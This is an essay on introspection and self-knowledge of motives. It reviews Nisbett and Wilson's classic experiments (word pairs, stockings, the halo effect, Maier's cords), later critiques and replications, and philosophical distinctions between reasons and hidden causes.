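# Testing whether people know their own reasons, and why it is hard to find a case where the reason is known

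## What is being tested when someone is asked why they acted?

People explain their own choices all the time, mostly without effort and without suspecting that they might be wrong. Philosophers have long asked what this self-knowledge rests on, and psychologists have tried to measure how accurate it is. Its accuracy is hard to measure because a researcher has to know why someone acted to judge whether their explanation is right, and in ordinary life the best evidence of that is usually the person's own explanation.

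A woman views two flats in one afternoon and rents the second. When a friend asks her why, she answers, "Because it is close to work." Whether she is right depends on which of at least four things the friend wanted to know.

### Four questions about one choice

The friend may want to know what she was thinking, for example that the walk to the office would take ten minutes or that she dreaded turning down the other landlord.

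More likely the friend wants to know which consideration she acted on. Philosophers call this her motivating reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) explains a motivating reason as a consideration in the light of which someone acts, and keeps it apart from goals, desires and emotions. On that usage the woman's wish for shorter mornings is not her reason. Her reason is something about the flat, namely that it is close to work. Nor does a motivating reason have to be true. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he believes, she has been unfaithful. She has not, yet her supposed infidelity is what he acts on. If the woman misread the map and the flat is an hour from her office, "because it is close to work" is a false description of the flat and still a correct report of why she took it. (Some philosophers would rather call a false consideration an "apparent"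 reason, but the label makes no difference to whether she has reported it correctly.)

The causes of her choice can include more than her reasons for it. Perhaps she took the second flat partly because she saw it last, and would have taken the other if the agent had reversed the order. Viewing order would then be a hidden cause, meaning a factor that changes what a person does but isn't a consideration the person acts on. The philosopher Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, gives the example of a smell from a bakery that makes a passer-by hungry, so that he goes in and buys a loaf. The smell influenced him, but it was not his reason for buying bread. He may still have noticed it, since a cause of this kind is hidden only from his deliberation.

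Last, the friend may be asking what would justify the choice. The *Reasons for Action* entry describes an imaginary Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. Her press office could make an excellent and entirely true case for the tax without mentioning why she introduced it. Similarly, the second flat may have had lower rent and better light than the first, but the woman who rented it may not have chosen it for either reason.

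The difference between justification and motivation is clearest when someone has two reasons for doing something and acts on only one of them. A person may have two reasons to hoover early in the morning: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. They may hoover only because of the first. Donald Davidson used this possibility in 1963 to argue that the reasons people act on are causes of what they do. Both reasons would make sense of the hoovering, so something has to distinguish the one that moved the person, and in his view it is the causal connection.

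In *On Self-Knowledge of Motives*, Hubacher Haerle likewise holds that people know their motive only if their belief picks out a factor that played a causal part in the action. He contrasts this with the looser sense of "motive" in detective stories, where the gardener can have a motive for the murder although the butler did it. Not every philosopher accepts that reasons are causes, but an experimenter has to assume something close to that, because an experiment could not detect a reason that made no difference to what anyone did.

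Researchers score a report as right or wrong against an independent standard called the ground truth. When a person reports her motivating reason, the ground truth is which consideration she acted on. Researchers can't establish this just by listing the considerations she had in mind or judging which of them were good.

### Reporting a thought and reporting a reason

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people routinely confuse being able to say what they were thinking with being able to say why they acted. They granted that a person knows many things about herself that observers don't know, or don't know as well: what she is attending to, what her sensations are, what she feels, how she evaluates things and what she plans. But they doubted that she can observe the mental processes by which one thing led to another.

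In one of their examples, they asked an acquaintance how he had just retrieved his mother's maiden name from memory. He said he knew exactly how: he had first thought of his uncle's last name, which is the same. He may well have thought of his uncle first, but his answer doesn't explain how the uncle's name came to mind.

Similarly, the woman with the flat might recall perfectly that she thought of the short walk to work just before she signed. If she says she signed because of the walk, she is also claiming that she acted on that thought, and her recall does not establish that. She might have settled on the flat an hour earlier for its garden, and thought of the walk afterwards as something pleasant to tell people. Or she might have chosen the flat for its distance from work without ever putting that into words, in which case a faithful transcript of her thoughts would leave out her reason.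 So a method that is good at catching what people are thinking does not necessarily show whether they know why they act.

However, the claim that people know their reasons is more modest than it may look. Wiland (2015), in *Reasons for action*, describes a common philosophical view that people who act for a reason can usually tell what it was, and that their knowledge of it is "distinctively first-personal". Someone who holds this view can consistently admit that she doesn't know how she weighed distance against rent, or why distance matters so much to her, because she claims only to know what she went by.

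### How a report can be true without introspection

"Distinctively first-personal" is the difficult part to test. Here, introspection means finding out about one's own mental states or processes in a way not open to an outside observer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists three minimum conditions that most philosophers of mind would impose. The process must produce judgements that are about the mind and not the outside world, about one's own mind only, and about what is happening now or was happening a moment ago. By the last condition, working out in June why one rented a flat in March is not introspection, although people would call it that in everyday speech.

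A person can learn the truth about herself in ways that fail these conditions, such as by watching her own behaviour. The encyclopedia's examples are someone who concludes that she likes Thai food because she keeps driving across town to get it, and someone who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in the mirror. The flat-hunter might notice that every flat she saved was within a mile of her office and infer that distance was what she cared about. That inference would be sound, but anyone who saw the same pattern could have made it.

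A person asked why she acted can also draw on common knowledge of what motivates people. Nisbett and Wilson imagine asking someone why he enjoyed a party and hearing that he liked the people there. He may have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, come up with the obvious answer, and checked only that the people he most dislikes weren't there.

Formal training is another such route. Teachers tell clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how much weight to give each indicator when they judge a patient or a stock. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that when such people describe with some accuracy what they relied on, they may be reciting the rules they learned. To check this, they proposed asking for the weights before the person had seen any of the cases, or asking a stockbroker what weights a neighbouring stockbroker would use. If those answers predict someone's actual judgements as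 well as his report about himself does, the report is no evidence that he drew on anything beyond his training.

Only some of these routes produce knowledge, because Hubacher Haerle's second condition on knowing a motive is that the belief must not be true merely by accident. The woman who studies her saved listings can meet this condition. She does not meet it if she says "because it is close to work" only because that is what people say about flats, even if that happens to be her reason. Her answer would then be a confabulation, a sincere but false or ungrounded explanation of one's own choice. Jefferson, writing on confabulation and rationalisation, describes the relevant cases as inaccurate explanations of what one has done that lack an adequate link to the facts. Most confabulations are false, but they count as confabulations because they lack this link.

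People sometimes confabulate, or make up, reasons for their attitudes, but this does not settle whether they have any special way of knowing the real ones. Keeling, in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, holds that people confabulate because they want to have met a rational obligation to explain their attitudes from knowledge of the reasons behind them. She concludes, against the usual reading, that such cases give us reason to think people do have distinctive access to why they hold their attitudes.

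Nisbett and Wilson's general remedy for lucky and inferred answers was the observer comparison, in which outsiders with the same public evidence also try to explain the person's choice. The person's own report would count as evidence of awareness only if it was more accurate than the outsiders'. Johansson et al. (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, treat this comparison as the 1977 paper's basic idea for determining how accurate introspective reports are. Taken alone, though, the comparison measures only whether the person has an advantage over the outsiders. If they all agree, they may all be right or all be wrong, and finding out which requires knowing the actual reason for the choice.

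Even when the true reason is known, comparing a person's answer with an outsider's guess can mislead. Suppose a stranger hears only that a woman rented a flat near her office, and guesses that she wanted a short commute. The woman gives the same answer and knows it by introspection. The tie provides no evidence of introspection, but doesn't rule it out. If she had done better than the stranger, that might only have been because she knows more about herself. She remembers giving up her last flat because of the train journey, and an outsider who knew this might have done as well as she did. A fair comparison is with someone who shares as much of her evidence as possible, though nobody else can fully share some of it, such as where her attention was during the viewing.

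### What a good test would need

These difficulties add up to three demands on a test of whether people know their own reasons:

1. The person acted on the reason in question.
2. The researcher can establish this without relying on the person's report.
3. The person could not have reached the correct answer by another route, such as watching her own behaviour or guessing from what usually moves people.

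A reason that meets the first two requirements is a known reason. If the first is not met, the experiment tests something other than whether people know their reasons. For example, a researcher who has established only that viewing order affected which flat people rent can test whether they are aware of that effect, but viewing order was never a consideration anyone acted on. If the second is not met, the researcher has no ground truth and ends up checking the person's report against itself or against the researcher's own hunch. If the third is not met, a correct answer may show only that the person has common sense. Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet.

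### Good conditions and bad ones

Here, a person reports their reasons under "optimal conditions" if they are paying attention, are willing to answer honestly, and are asked a clear question without delay.

Delay matters because a person who has forgotten what was in front of her has little to draw on except general beliefs about causes. Nisbett and Wilson therefore expected explanations to become more stereotyped the longer after the event people gave them. People must also be willing to report an influence they are aware of, and Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some of their own subjects may have denied one to avoid looking foolish.

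Researchers probably need to word the question more carefully than they have. "Why did you choose this?" can be a request for the consideration the person acted on or for whatever caused the choice, and both Sandis and Hubacher Haerle complain that psychologists fail to keep the two apart. Sandis gives the example of a cow that died of BSE. BSE was the reason for the cow's death, but nobody would say it was the cow's reason for dying. An experimenter who is looking for the cause will mark a participant wrong even if she correctly gives her reason.

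A failure under poor conditions is weak evidence about what people are able to do. Nisbett and Wilson accepted a version of this, writing that their studies do not suffice to show that people could never be accurate. Showing that would take procedures such as interrupting a process while it was under way, alerting people to attend to it, and coaching them in introspection. But in most of the research they reviewed, the question came immediately after the event, often within seconds, so delay cannot explain much of the failure there.

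Hubacher Haerle makes a different objection to the conditions, which is that the subjects in such studies had little time and nobody to talk to, whereas in real life a person who wonders about her motives can ask friends, keep a diary or see a therapist. He is probably right that these help, but mostly they don't improve introspection in the sense defined above. A friend may well lead the woman to the right answer by reminding her that she complained about her commute all winter, but the friend reached that answer by observing her.

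## What did the classic experiments show, and about whom?

Nisbett and Wilson came to doubt self-reports partly because of an awkward finding in their own field. Social psychologists had explained many results by supposing that people work out what is causing their feelings and then act on the answer. In one such experiment, Storms and Nisbett gave insomniacs a placebo pill and told them it would cause alertness and a racing heart. The researchers expected those who lay awake to blame the pill rather than their troubles for their agitation, and so to fall asleep sooner. The insomniacs did report getting to sleep 28% faster on those nights. But when the researchers asked why, the insomniacs mentioned an exam that had gone well, or a problem with a girlfriend that seemed to be sorting itself out. Almost all insisted that they had forgotten about the pill after taking it.

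Nisbett and Wilson took this as a sign that the insomniacs could not report the process that had helped them sleep. In a critical reply published in the same journal in 1978, Smith and Miller suspected that this argument served partly to protect the theory. If people have no access to their mental processes, their failure to report the thoughts a theory predicts is not evidence against it. The suspicion seems fair. But Nisbett and Wilson had pointed out that even if the theory was wrong about what went on in the insomniacs' heads, something about the instructions had changed how they slept, and the insomniacs didn't mention it.

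Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct introspective access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In their view, people explain these much as the man who enjoyed the party might have done, by looking for a plausible cause in the situation. People judge plausibility by theories that they mostly share with those around them, so they will often be right. If a stranger hits a man, the man will correctly say that he dislikes the stranger because of the blow, but Nisbett and Wilson's point is that anyone else could have worked that out too. They expected people to go wrong when the real influence was hard to notice or seemed an unlikely cause.

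Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson's claim could not be refuted, because its defenders could count both accurate and inaccurate reports as support. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983), a master's thesis that reviews the dispute, treats this as a real but not fatal weakness, provided that researchers decide in advance what counts as a plausible cause. The claim does rule out people explaining their own choices better than an outsider does, unless they have some private fact to go on, such as what they were paying attention to.

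### Four experiments

In the word-pair study, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 male psychology students memorise a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to steer their later answers. For example, they expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Each of the eight cues made students more likely to give its target word, and on average the share who did so rose from 10% without the cue to 20% with it.

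Immediately afterwards, the researchers asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them still remembered nearly all of the pairs, but almost none mentioned a pair as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, their mother used it, or they liked the box. When the researchers asked outright whether the pairs might have had an effect, about a third said they probably had.

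The stockings study came about by accident, since Nisbett and Wilson had been trying, without success, to manipulate the smell of clothes. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they showed 52 passers-by four pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. A larger study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found a preference for the right. No one mentioned position when explaining the choice, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that people had carried over a shopper's habit of holding off on the first things they see. (Whether position could have been anyone's reason for choosing, and not just a cause of the choice, is a separate question.)

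*The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the teacher study, in which 118 students watched a seven-minute interview with a Belgian lecturer who spoke English with a marked accent. Half saw him play a warm teacher who enjoyed discussion, and half saw him play a cold one who set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. Students who saw the warm version liked him much better, rating him 5.48 on average on an eight-point scale, against 3.18 for the cold version. The two groups also rated him differently on features that were supposed to be the same in both versions. Most who saw the warm teacher found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold teacher found them irritating. The first group was split about equally on whether his accent was appealing or irritating, and the great majority of the second group found it irritating.

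The researchers then asked 34 of the students whether their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings. Most said it hadn't. They asked another 56 whether the teacher's appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. On balance, those who had seen the cold version said all three had put them off. Nisbett and Wilson thought these students had cause and effect the wrong way round.

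That conclusion depends on the lecturer having looked, moved and sounded the same in both roles. To check, the researchers showed the interviews to 34 more students with the sound off, and these students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in the two versions. But a silent video can't show whether he softened his accent when he was being nice. Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that the students who disliked him may have been partly right. If his accent was unattractive, it could have lowered their opinion of him, and in that case the other group were mistaken in thinking that it had made no difference.

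The oldest of the four experiments is Norman Maier's from 1931, which Nisbett and Wilson describe in their review. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a cluttered laboratory and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Most people quickly found some solutions, such as lengthening a cord with an extension lead, and each time Maier asked for a different one. Few thought of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. After a person had been stuck for several minutes, Maier, who had been wandering around the room, casually set a cord swinging. The person typically thought of the pendulum solution within 45 seconds.

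When Maier asked people how they got the idea, they said it had just dawned on them or was the only thing left to try. One, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord and said they had used it.

Maier also used a decoy hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had established did not help people solve the problem. He showed some people this useless hint first and the useful one afterwards. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and denied that the other had played any part. Nisbett and Wilson argued that this casts doubt even on the third of people who had correctly named the swinging cord, since they may have named it only because they had no more plausible explanation. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the people shown the decoy were a different group, and people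 with a tempting wrong answer available may go wrong where others would remember correctly.

### Outsiders guessed much the same

Nisbett and Wilson also wanted to know where these explanations came from, so they described the word-pair study to people who had not taken part and asked how likely each cue was to produce its target. The cues these outsiders rated as likely to work tended to be the ones the students had said influenced them. Both sets of judgements had a slight negative correlation with the cues' actual effects.

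The researchers also gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. The students read it with or without two descriptive paragraphs, then said how strongly it had affected them emotionally. Neither paragraph made a detectable difference. But 86% of the students who had read one of them, a description of the baby's filthy crib, said it had increased the impact. When the researchers later showed that description to students who had read the passage without it, a similar share predicted that it would have increased the impact.

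When a person and an outsider both get the answer right, as the flat-hunter and the stranger did, the person may still have introspected. It is harder to see what introspection could have contributed if they both make the same mistakes. If the students had been observing their own minds, even imperfectly, there is no obvious reason why their errors should have matched those of people who had only heard the experiment described. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), however, argues that treating this resemblance as evidence of a lack of access confounds tests of the hypothesis. For example, both groups may have been responding to the same hints about what the experimenter hoped to hear.

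Similar hints may have influenced answers in another of the 1977 studies. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The experimenter then apologised for the noise and asked them to mark whether it had affected each of their ratings. The noise had no measurable effect, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating. Some may have said so out of politeness after the apology. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that such pressure could have contributed to their results in the studies where the factor had no effect. It is much less likely to explain the stockings result, since the interviewer's question invited shoppers to say yes and nearly all of them said no.

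### How the researchers picked their situations

Nisbett and Wilson wrote that they had chosen situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. They looked for influences people would fail to detect, and for things people would wrongly believe had influenced them.

The researchers admitted that most of the factors they expected to influence people had no effect, and that many they expected to have no effect did influence them. Overall, their predictions were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. They thought this made their selection of experiments less of a problem, because they could hardly have rigged the set if they couldn't tell in advance what would affect people.

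The two psychologists predicted other people's reactions poorly, which helps to some extent because it means they weren't simply collecting situations whose effects they already understood. It also fits their thesis rather well, since they were making those predictions as outsiders. But the studies still weren't a representative sample of human choices. The psychologists looked for influences that people would overlook, and it is easy to guess that few shoppers will mention the position of a pair of stockings.

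The share of wrong answers in these studies is not an estimate of how often people are wrong about themselves, because it depends on which situations a researcher includes. A researcher who asked a hundred people why they disliked a stranger who had just hit them would find almost perfect accuracy, while one who asked about the order of objects on a table might find almost none. To get a general rate, a researcher would have to sample from the choices people actually make and explain, and no one has a list of those. The studies can show that people sometimes fail to report an influence even when they answer immediately, the question is about something ordinary, and they clearly remember that the influence was there. They also provide evidence about when to expect this kind of error.

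### Which individuals were influenced?

It is hard to establish even whether the people in these experiments were wrong. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that the experimenters had compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups, and that such a comparison cannot establish what any particular person was able to report (summarised in Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*).

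The word pairs show why. Suppose 100 students have learned "ocean-moon" and the experiment's average figures apply to them. Twenty say "Tide", but about 10 of the 100 would have said it anyway, judging by students who never saw the pair. So when one of the 20 insists that he said "Tide" because his mother uses it, and not because of the pair, he may well be right.

How many of the 20 did the cue move? If learning the pair never stops anyone from saying "Tide", the answer is 10. The 10 who would have said it anyway still say it, and the other 10 say it because of the cue. But the cue might put some people off. A student might notice that he has the sea on his mind, decide that "Tide" is too obvious, and name another brand. Allowing for this, there are four kinds of student:

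| | Would say "Tide" without the cue | Would not say "Tide" without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Says "Tide" with the cue | *a* (unaffected) | *m* (moved to it) |
| Does not say "Tide" with the cue | *d* (put off it) | *n* (unaffected) |

The experiment gives two totals. With the cue, 20 students say "Tide", so *a* + *m* = 20. Without it, 10 would, so *a* + *d* = 10. Therefore *m* = 10 + *d*. Since *d* can be anything from 0 to 10, the cue moved between 10 and 20 students. For it to have moved 20, it must also have put off all 10 students who would otherwise have said "Tide". That is hard to believe, but the experiment can't exclude it, because each student answered the detergent question only once, with or without the cue.

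"Moved" here means only that the student would not have said "Tide" without the cue. A student who would have said it anyway might still have thought of it through the cue this time, just as a man who was going to walk to the shop might accept a lift instead. Comparing the groups can't reveal that either.

The figures of 10% and 20% are also averages over eight targets. For one target, the share might have risen from 2% to 12%, which would mean the cue moved at least 10 of every 12 students who gave it. For another, the share might have risen from 30% to 40%, and the cue could have moved as few as 10 of every 40. Across all eight, the cues moved about half or more of the students who gave a target, subject to the sampling error in a study of 81 people.

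Part of Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion still holds. Any one student's denial may be true. But if the cues influenced at least half of the students who gave a target, and almost nobody mentioned a cue when asked for an explanation, then many explanations left out something that had made a difference, though we can't tell which ones.

The evidence from direct questioning is weaker. When asked, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. Suppose the same was true of the 20 who said "Tide", so that about 7 of them agreed. If the pairs changed only 10 answers, those 7 students could all be right, and as few as 3 might have wrongly denied an effect. So most of this study's evidence that people don't know their own reasons comes from what students didn't volunteer, and people leave things out of an explanation for many reasons besides not knowing them.

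An answer that leaves something out can still be true in what it does say. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that their cues were often necessary but not sufficient for a response, and that people may often have been right to think something else mattered more. Perhaps the cue only worked on students who already knew Tide because their mothers used it.

Smith and Miller's objection applies much less to Maier's cord experiment. Among people who give a response after a cue, the smallest share who can owe it to the cue is the rate with the cue minus the rate without it, divided by the rate with it. When hardly anyone would have produced the response unaided, that share is close to one. To use invented numbers, if 5 people in 100 would have thought of the pendulum in the next minute anyway, and 60 did so after seeing the cord swing, then at least 55 of those 60 owed the idea to the hint. Maier's results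 were probably similar, because his participants had been stuck for several minutes and most people could not find this solution on their own. Fewer than a third reported the hint, so many of the others must have been wrong to leave it out. The experiment's weakness is that it used a single spatial puzzle, and Nisbett and Wilson noted that people may find spatial reasoning especially hard to put into words.

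A reader commenting on *The limits of introspection*, an online essay about these studies, raised the same worry about an experiment with electric shocks. Nisbett and Schachter gave some people a placebo and told them it would cause palpitations and trembling. Those people accepted four times as much current as the others, but only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. The commenter asked whether the pill might have affected only those 3. If "four times" is a ratio of averages and the other 9 accepted a normal amount, those 3 would have had to accept 13 times the normal amount on average. This seems unlikely, but ruling it out would require each person's figures, which Nisbett and Wilson did not report.

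The problem also arises when a factor has no effect on average. The power saw did not change the students' average ratings, and Nisbett and Wilson concluded that those who said it had lowered theirs were mistaken. But the average would also have stayed the same if the noise had lowered some students' ratings by annoying them, raised others' by making them concentrate harder, and the two effects had cancelled out. Then some of the students who reported a drop would have been right. Still, more than half of the students reported a drop, and it would be quite a coincidence if higher ratings from the others had cancelled all of those drops, so I expect many of the reports were wrong here too.

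### The awareness ratio

In the word-pair study, Nisbett and Wilson compared reports with effects by calculating an "awareness ratio" for each target word. They divided the number of students who reported that the cues had influenced them by an estimate of how many the cues had actually influenced. The estimate was the number of cued students who gave the target minus the number of uncued students who gave it. A ratio of 100% would mean that as many students reported an influence as were influenced. The eight ratios ran from 0 to 244%, which Nisbett and Wilson took as a sign that even the students who acknowledged the cues weren't really aware of them.

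The ratio can't show that, because it only compares two totals. Suppose 8 of 40 cued students say "Tide", 4 of 40 uncued students do, and 3 students report an influence. The estimate is that the cue influenced 4 students, so the ratio is 3 out of 4, or 75%. But all 3 could be students who would have said "Tide" anyway, while the 4 whom the cue influenced reported no influence.

The ratio is also unstable when the numbers are small. If 2 more of the uncued students had said "Tide", the estimated number of students influenced would have dropped from 4 to 2, and the same 3 reports would have given a ratio of 150%. The estimate is also a minimum, because it leaves out anyone whose move towards the target was offset by someone else's move away from it. A ratio above 100% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone falsely claimed to have been influenced. The slight negative correlation between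 reported and real effects is better evidence against awareness, but with only eight cues it isn't strong evidence either.

### One job applicant, five facts about her

Nisbett and Bellows tested both halves of the 1977 thesis, that people are accurate only where common beliefs are accurate and that outsiders do equally well. They asked women to read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and then said how the facts had influenced each judgement. Outsiders who had not seen the file answered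 general questions, such as how a person's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her.

To find the real effect of, say, the coffee, Nisbett and Bellows took the average rating from readers whose file included the spill and subtracted the average from readers whose file did not. They then correlated these effects with the average reports:

| Judgement | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
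|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows that good grades are supposed to count, but the outsiders were just as accurate (.98). On the other three judgements, Nisbett and Wilson described the readers' accuracy as nil.

"Nil" is too strong, because each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one pair for each fact about the applicant. With five points, a correlation must reach about .88 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so a correlation of .14 is compatible with anything from no accuracy to a good deal of it.

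Averaging also hides how accurate individual readers were. If the car accident made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and every reader reported this correctly, the average effect and the average report would both be zero. The analysis would not show that every reader was right.

Smith and Miller obtained the data and compared each reader's ratings with her reports. According to MacCoun, they found small but significant correlations, in that readers who said a fact had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings on the item in question. Smith and Miller called this clear evidence that people have access to their mental processes.

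The reanalysis is evidence that the reports contained some information about individuals, which the original analysis had missed. It is less clear that this information came from introspection. A reader who remembered giving a high rating for sympathy could have inferred that the accident had raised it. Or she might already have believed that suffering makes people kinder, and used that belief both to rate the applicant and to explain her rating. An outsider who knew her rating or her belief might have explained the rating just as accurately. So the reanalysis leaves open whether people know their own reasons in a way that others can't.

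According to MacCoun, several critics thought the design was unfair because nobody can be expected to notice the effect of a spilled cup of coffee after reading only one file, with the spill or without it. Even the researchers could only find the effect by comparing the two groups. Nisbett and Ross replied that a person who saw both versions could work out the answer from the change in her own ratings. They added that in life, too, people meet either a warm Belgian lecturer or a cold one, never two who are otherwise identical. Both sides have a point, because the single-file design makes it hard for readers to succeed without introspection but also hard for anyone to tell which readers succeeded. Later researchers gave each person many cases to judge, and MacCoun reports results on both sides.

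### What happened when others repeated the work

Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, repeated part of the Nisbett and Bellows experiment with 96 business students in France. They kept three of the five facts (the academic record, the coffee and the accident) and also varied the students' task. Half of the students had to form an overall impression of the applicant, as a personnel director would, and the other half had to memorise as many details as they could.

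The original result appeared again among the students who formed an impression. Across the twelve combinations of fact and judgement, the correlation between reported and real effects was .25, which was not statistically significant. Among the students who memorised the file, the correlation was .97.

Beauvois and Cambon thought the result might be partly due to the memorisers still remembering the facts when they explained their judgements, but they favoured another explanation. Someone forming an impression draws small conclusions as she reads, and each one affects how she interprets the next fact, so by the end she may remember the conclusions but not what led to them. Someone memorising the facts has drawn no conclusions yet. When the researchers ask her for a judgement, she works it out from common beliefs about what sort of person has accidents or good grades, the same beliefs people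 use when they explain themselves.

The results fit this explanation. The two groups gave similar accounts of what had influenced them (the correlation between their reports was .85), but the facts had influenced them differently. For example, the students who formed an impression were more inclined than the memorisers to think the applicant nice when she had spilled the coffee. So the memorisers seem to have been accurate mainly because their judgements had come to match the usual explanations, not because they were better at observing themselves. Beauvois and Cambon also worked with group averages, and only twelve of them, so the usual caution applies.

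The figures given here for the other experiments come from the original studies. Wilson and Nisbett published four similar experiments in 1978 and again described people's reports as highly inaccurate, but these were not independent replications because the same researchers ran them. The preference for the right-hand item did at least appear with both the nightgowns and the stockings. The sizes of these effects, such as the doubling from 10% to 20% or the ratio of four to one, are less certain than their direction, but the argument that many people left out a real influence depends only on the direction being right and the effect being reasonably large.

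## Does finding a hidden cause show that the stated reason was wrong?

Shoppers in the stockings study tended to choose the pair on the right and to explain the choice by its knit, weave or sheerness. Sandis accepts that position influenced the shoppers without their knowing it, but he thinks this does not show that they were wrong about their reasons. A person can correctly report what she based her choice on without knowing everything that caused it.

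### A cause behind the reason

Sandis imagines a Professor Moody, who believes he grades essays purely on merit, although his moods affect his grading. He finds a student's reference to Julio Iglesias pedestrian when he might have found it imaginative in a different mood.

Suppose Moody gives the essay a low mark and, when a colleague asks why, says it was pedestrian. Sandis agrees that Moody deceives himself about how he grades, but thinks an answer like this can still be true. Moody's bad mood may have made him believe the essay was pedestrian, think this was a good reason for a low mark, or give that reason more weight than usual. His mood is not his reason for the low mark in any of these cases.

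The argument goes as follows:

1. A person's reason is a consideration she acts on, which is something she takes to be true.
2. A hidden cause can explain why she took it to be true, or why it mattered to her.
3. Something that explains why she had a reason is not, just because of that, a reason she acted on.
4. So finding the hidden cause leaves open whether she acted on the reason she gave.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is hard to fault. A woman's childhood may explain why she hates long journeys, but when she rents a flat near her office, what she likes about the flat is the short journey to work, not her childhood.

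The shopper may have chosen the last pair of stockings in the row because it seemed smoother, and its position may have made it seem smoother. If so, she was right about her reason, even though the stockings were identical and she was wrong to think one pair was smoother.

Sandis discusses an older marketing study in which something like this may have happened. Researchers gave housewives the same detergent in three different boxes to try for a few weeks and asked which was best for delicate clothes. The women said the detergent in the yellow box was too strong, and some said it had ruined their clothes. Many complained that the detergent in the blue box left clothes looking dirty, while the one in the box with a mixture of colours got overwhelmingly good reports. The story comes from a 1957 book about advertising, so it isn't strong evidence. Still, it is easy to believe that the colour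 of the box changed how the washing looked to these women, and that they preferred the third detergent because they thought it washed better.

The same reasoning applies to discrimination. Sandis describes Frank, who gives a job to Arno rather than Maureen because he believes Arno types faster. Maureen types at least as fast, and Frank believes otherwise only because of a bias against women that he doesn't know he has. Sandis holds that typing speed was still Frank's reason. The bias affected the decision by changing what Frank believed about the candidates. Sandis thinks this distinction between reasons and hidden causes matters in law, since whether an act of discrimination counts as a hate crime could depend on whether the person acted for reasons relating to race.

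The argument does not show that everything the shoppers said was true. If position made one pair seem smoother and they chose it for that, position did affect their choice, and they were wrong to deny it. Sandis wants to know exactly what the interviewer asked. A shopper who took the question to mean "Did you pick this pair because it was on the right?" could truthfully say no.

Keeling finds it odd, and rather uncharitable, to suppose that the identical stockings seemed different to the shoppers from the start. The teacher study gives some reason to disagree with her, because the same mannerisms appealed to students who liked the lecturer and irritated other students. Someone who has to name the best of four pairs will also be looking for differences. But the researchers did not record how smooth each pair seemed to the shoppers before they chose, so the stockings study can't settle this.

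### Could any hidden cause count against a stated reason?

A defender of the shoppers could use this argument to protect a stated reason from any hidden cause a researcher finds, by claiming that the cause worked through the reason. If the lighting influenced people, the defender can say it made the stockings look sheerer, and if the order influenced them, that it made the last pair feel softer. But if no discovery about causes could count against a stated reason, nobody could test the claim that people know their reasons. Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson's thesis was untestable, and the objection is just as damaging to the opposite thesis.

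Sandis does allow that a stated reason is idle if the hidden cause would have produced the same action no matter what the person took her reason to be. He thinks packaging does not work like this, because a fancy box sells a product only by making people believe the product is good.

This test relies on the distinction between having a reason for an action and acting because of it, as in the case of the early-morning hoovering. Davidson drew this distinction in 1963, in an essay reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). He took reasons to be causes, and each reason to be a pair of mental states, wanting something and believing that an action would achieve it. Many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus.

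Even if Sandis is right about how the stockings seemed to the shoppers, Davidson's distinction means they could still be wrong about why they chose as they did. A shopper may have felt that the last pair was smoother, and chosen it, but not for that reason. Its position could have caused the feeling and the choice separately, as a fever causes both a headache and shivering.

If reasons are causes, an obvious test is to ask what the person would have done without the consideration. Would the woman have rented the flat if she had not believed it was close to work? The test has to change her belief, not just the flat's location, because she acts on what she believes, and it has to leave her other beliefs about the flat unchanged. If she would have rented it anyway, the distance seems to have made no difference.

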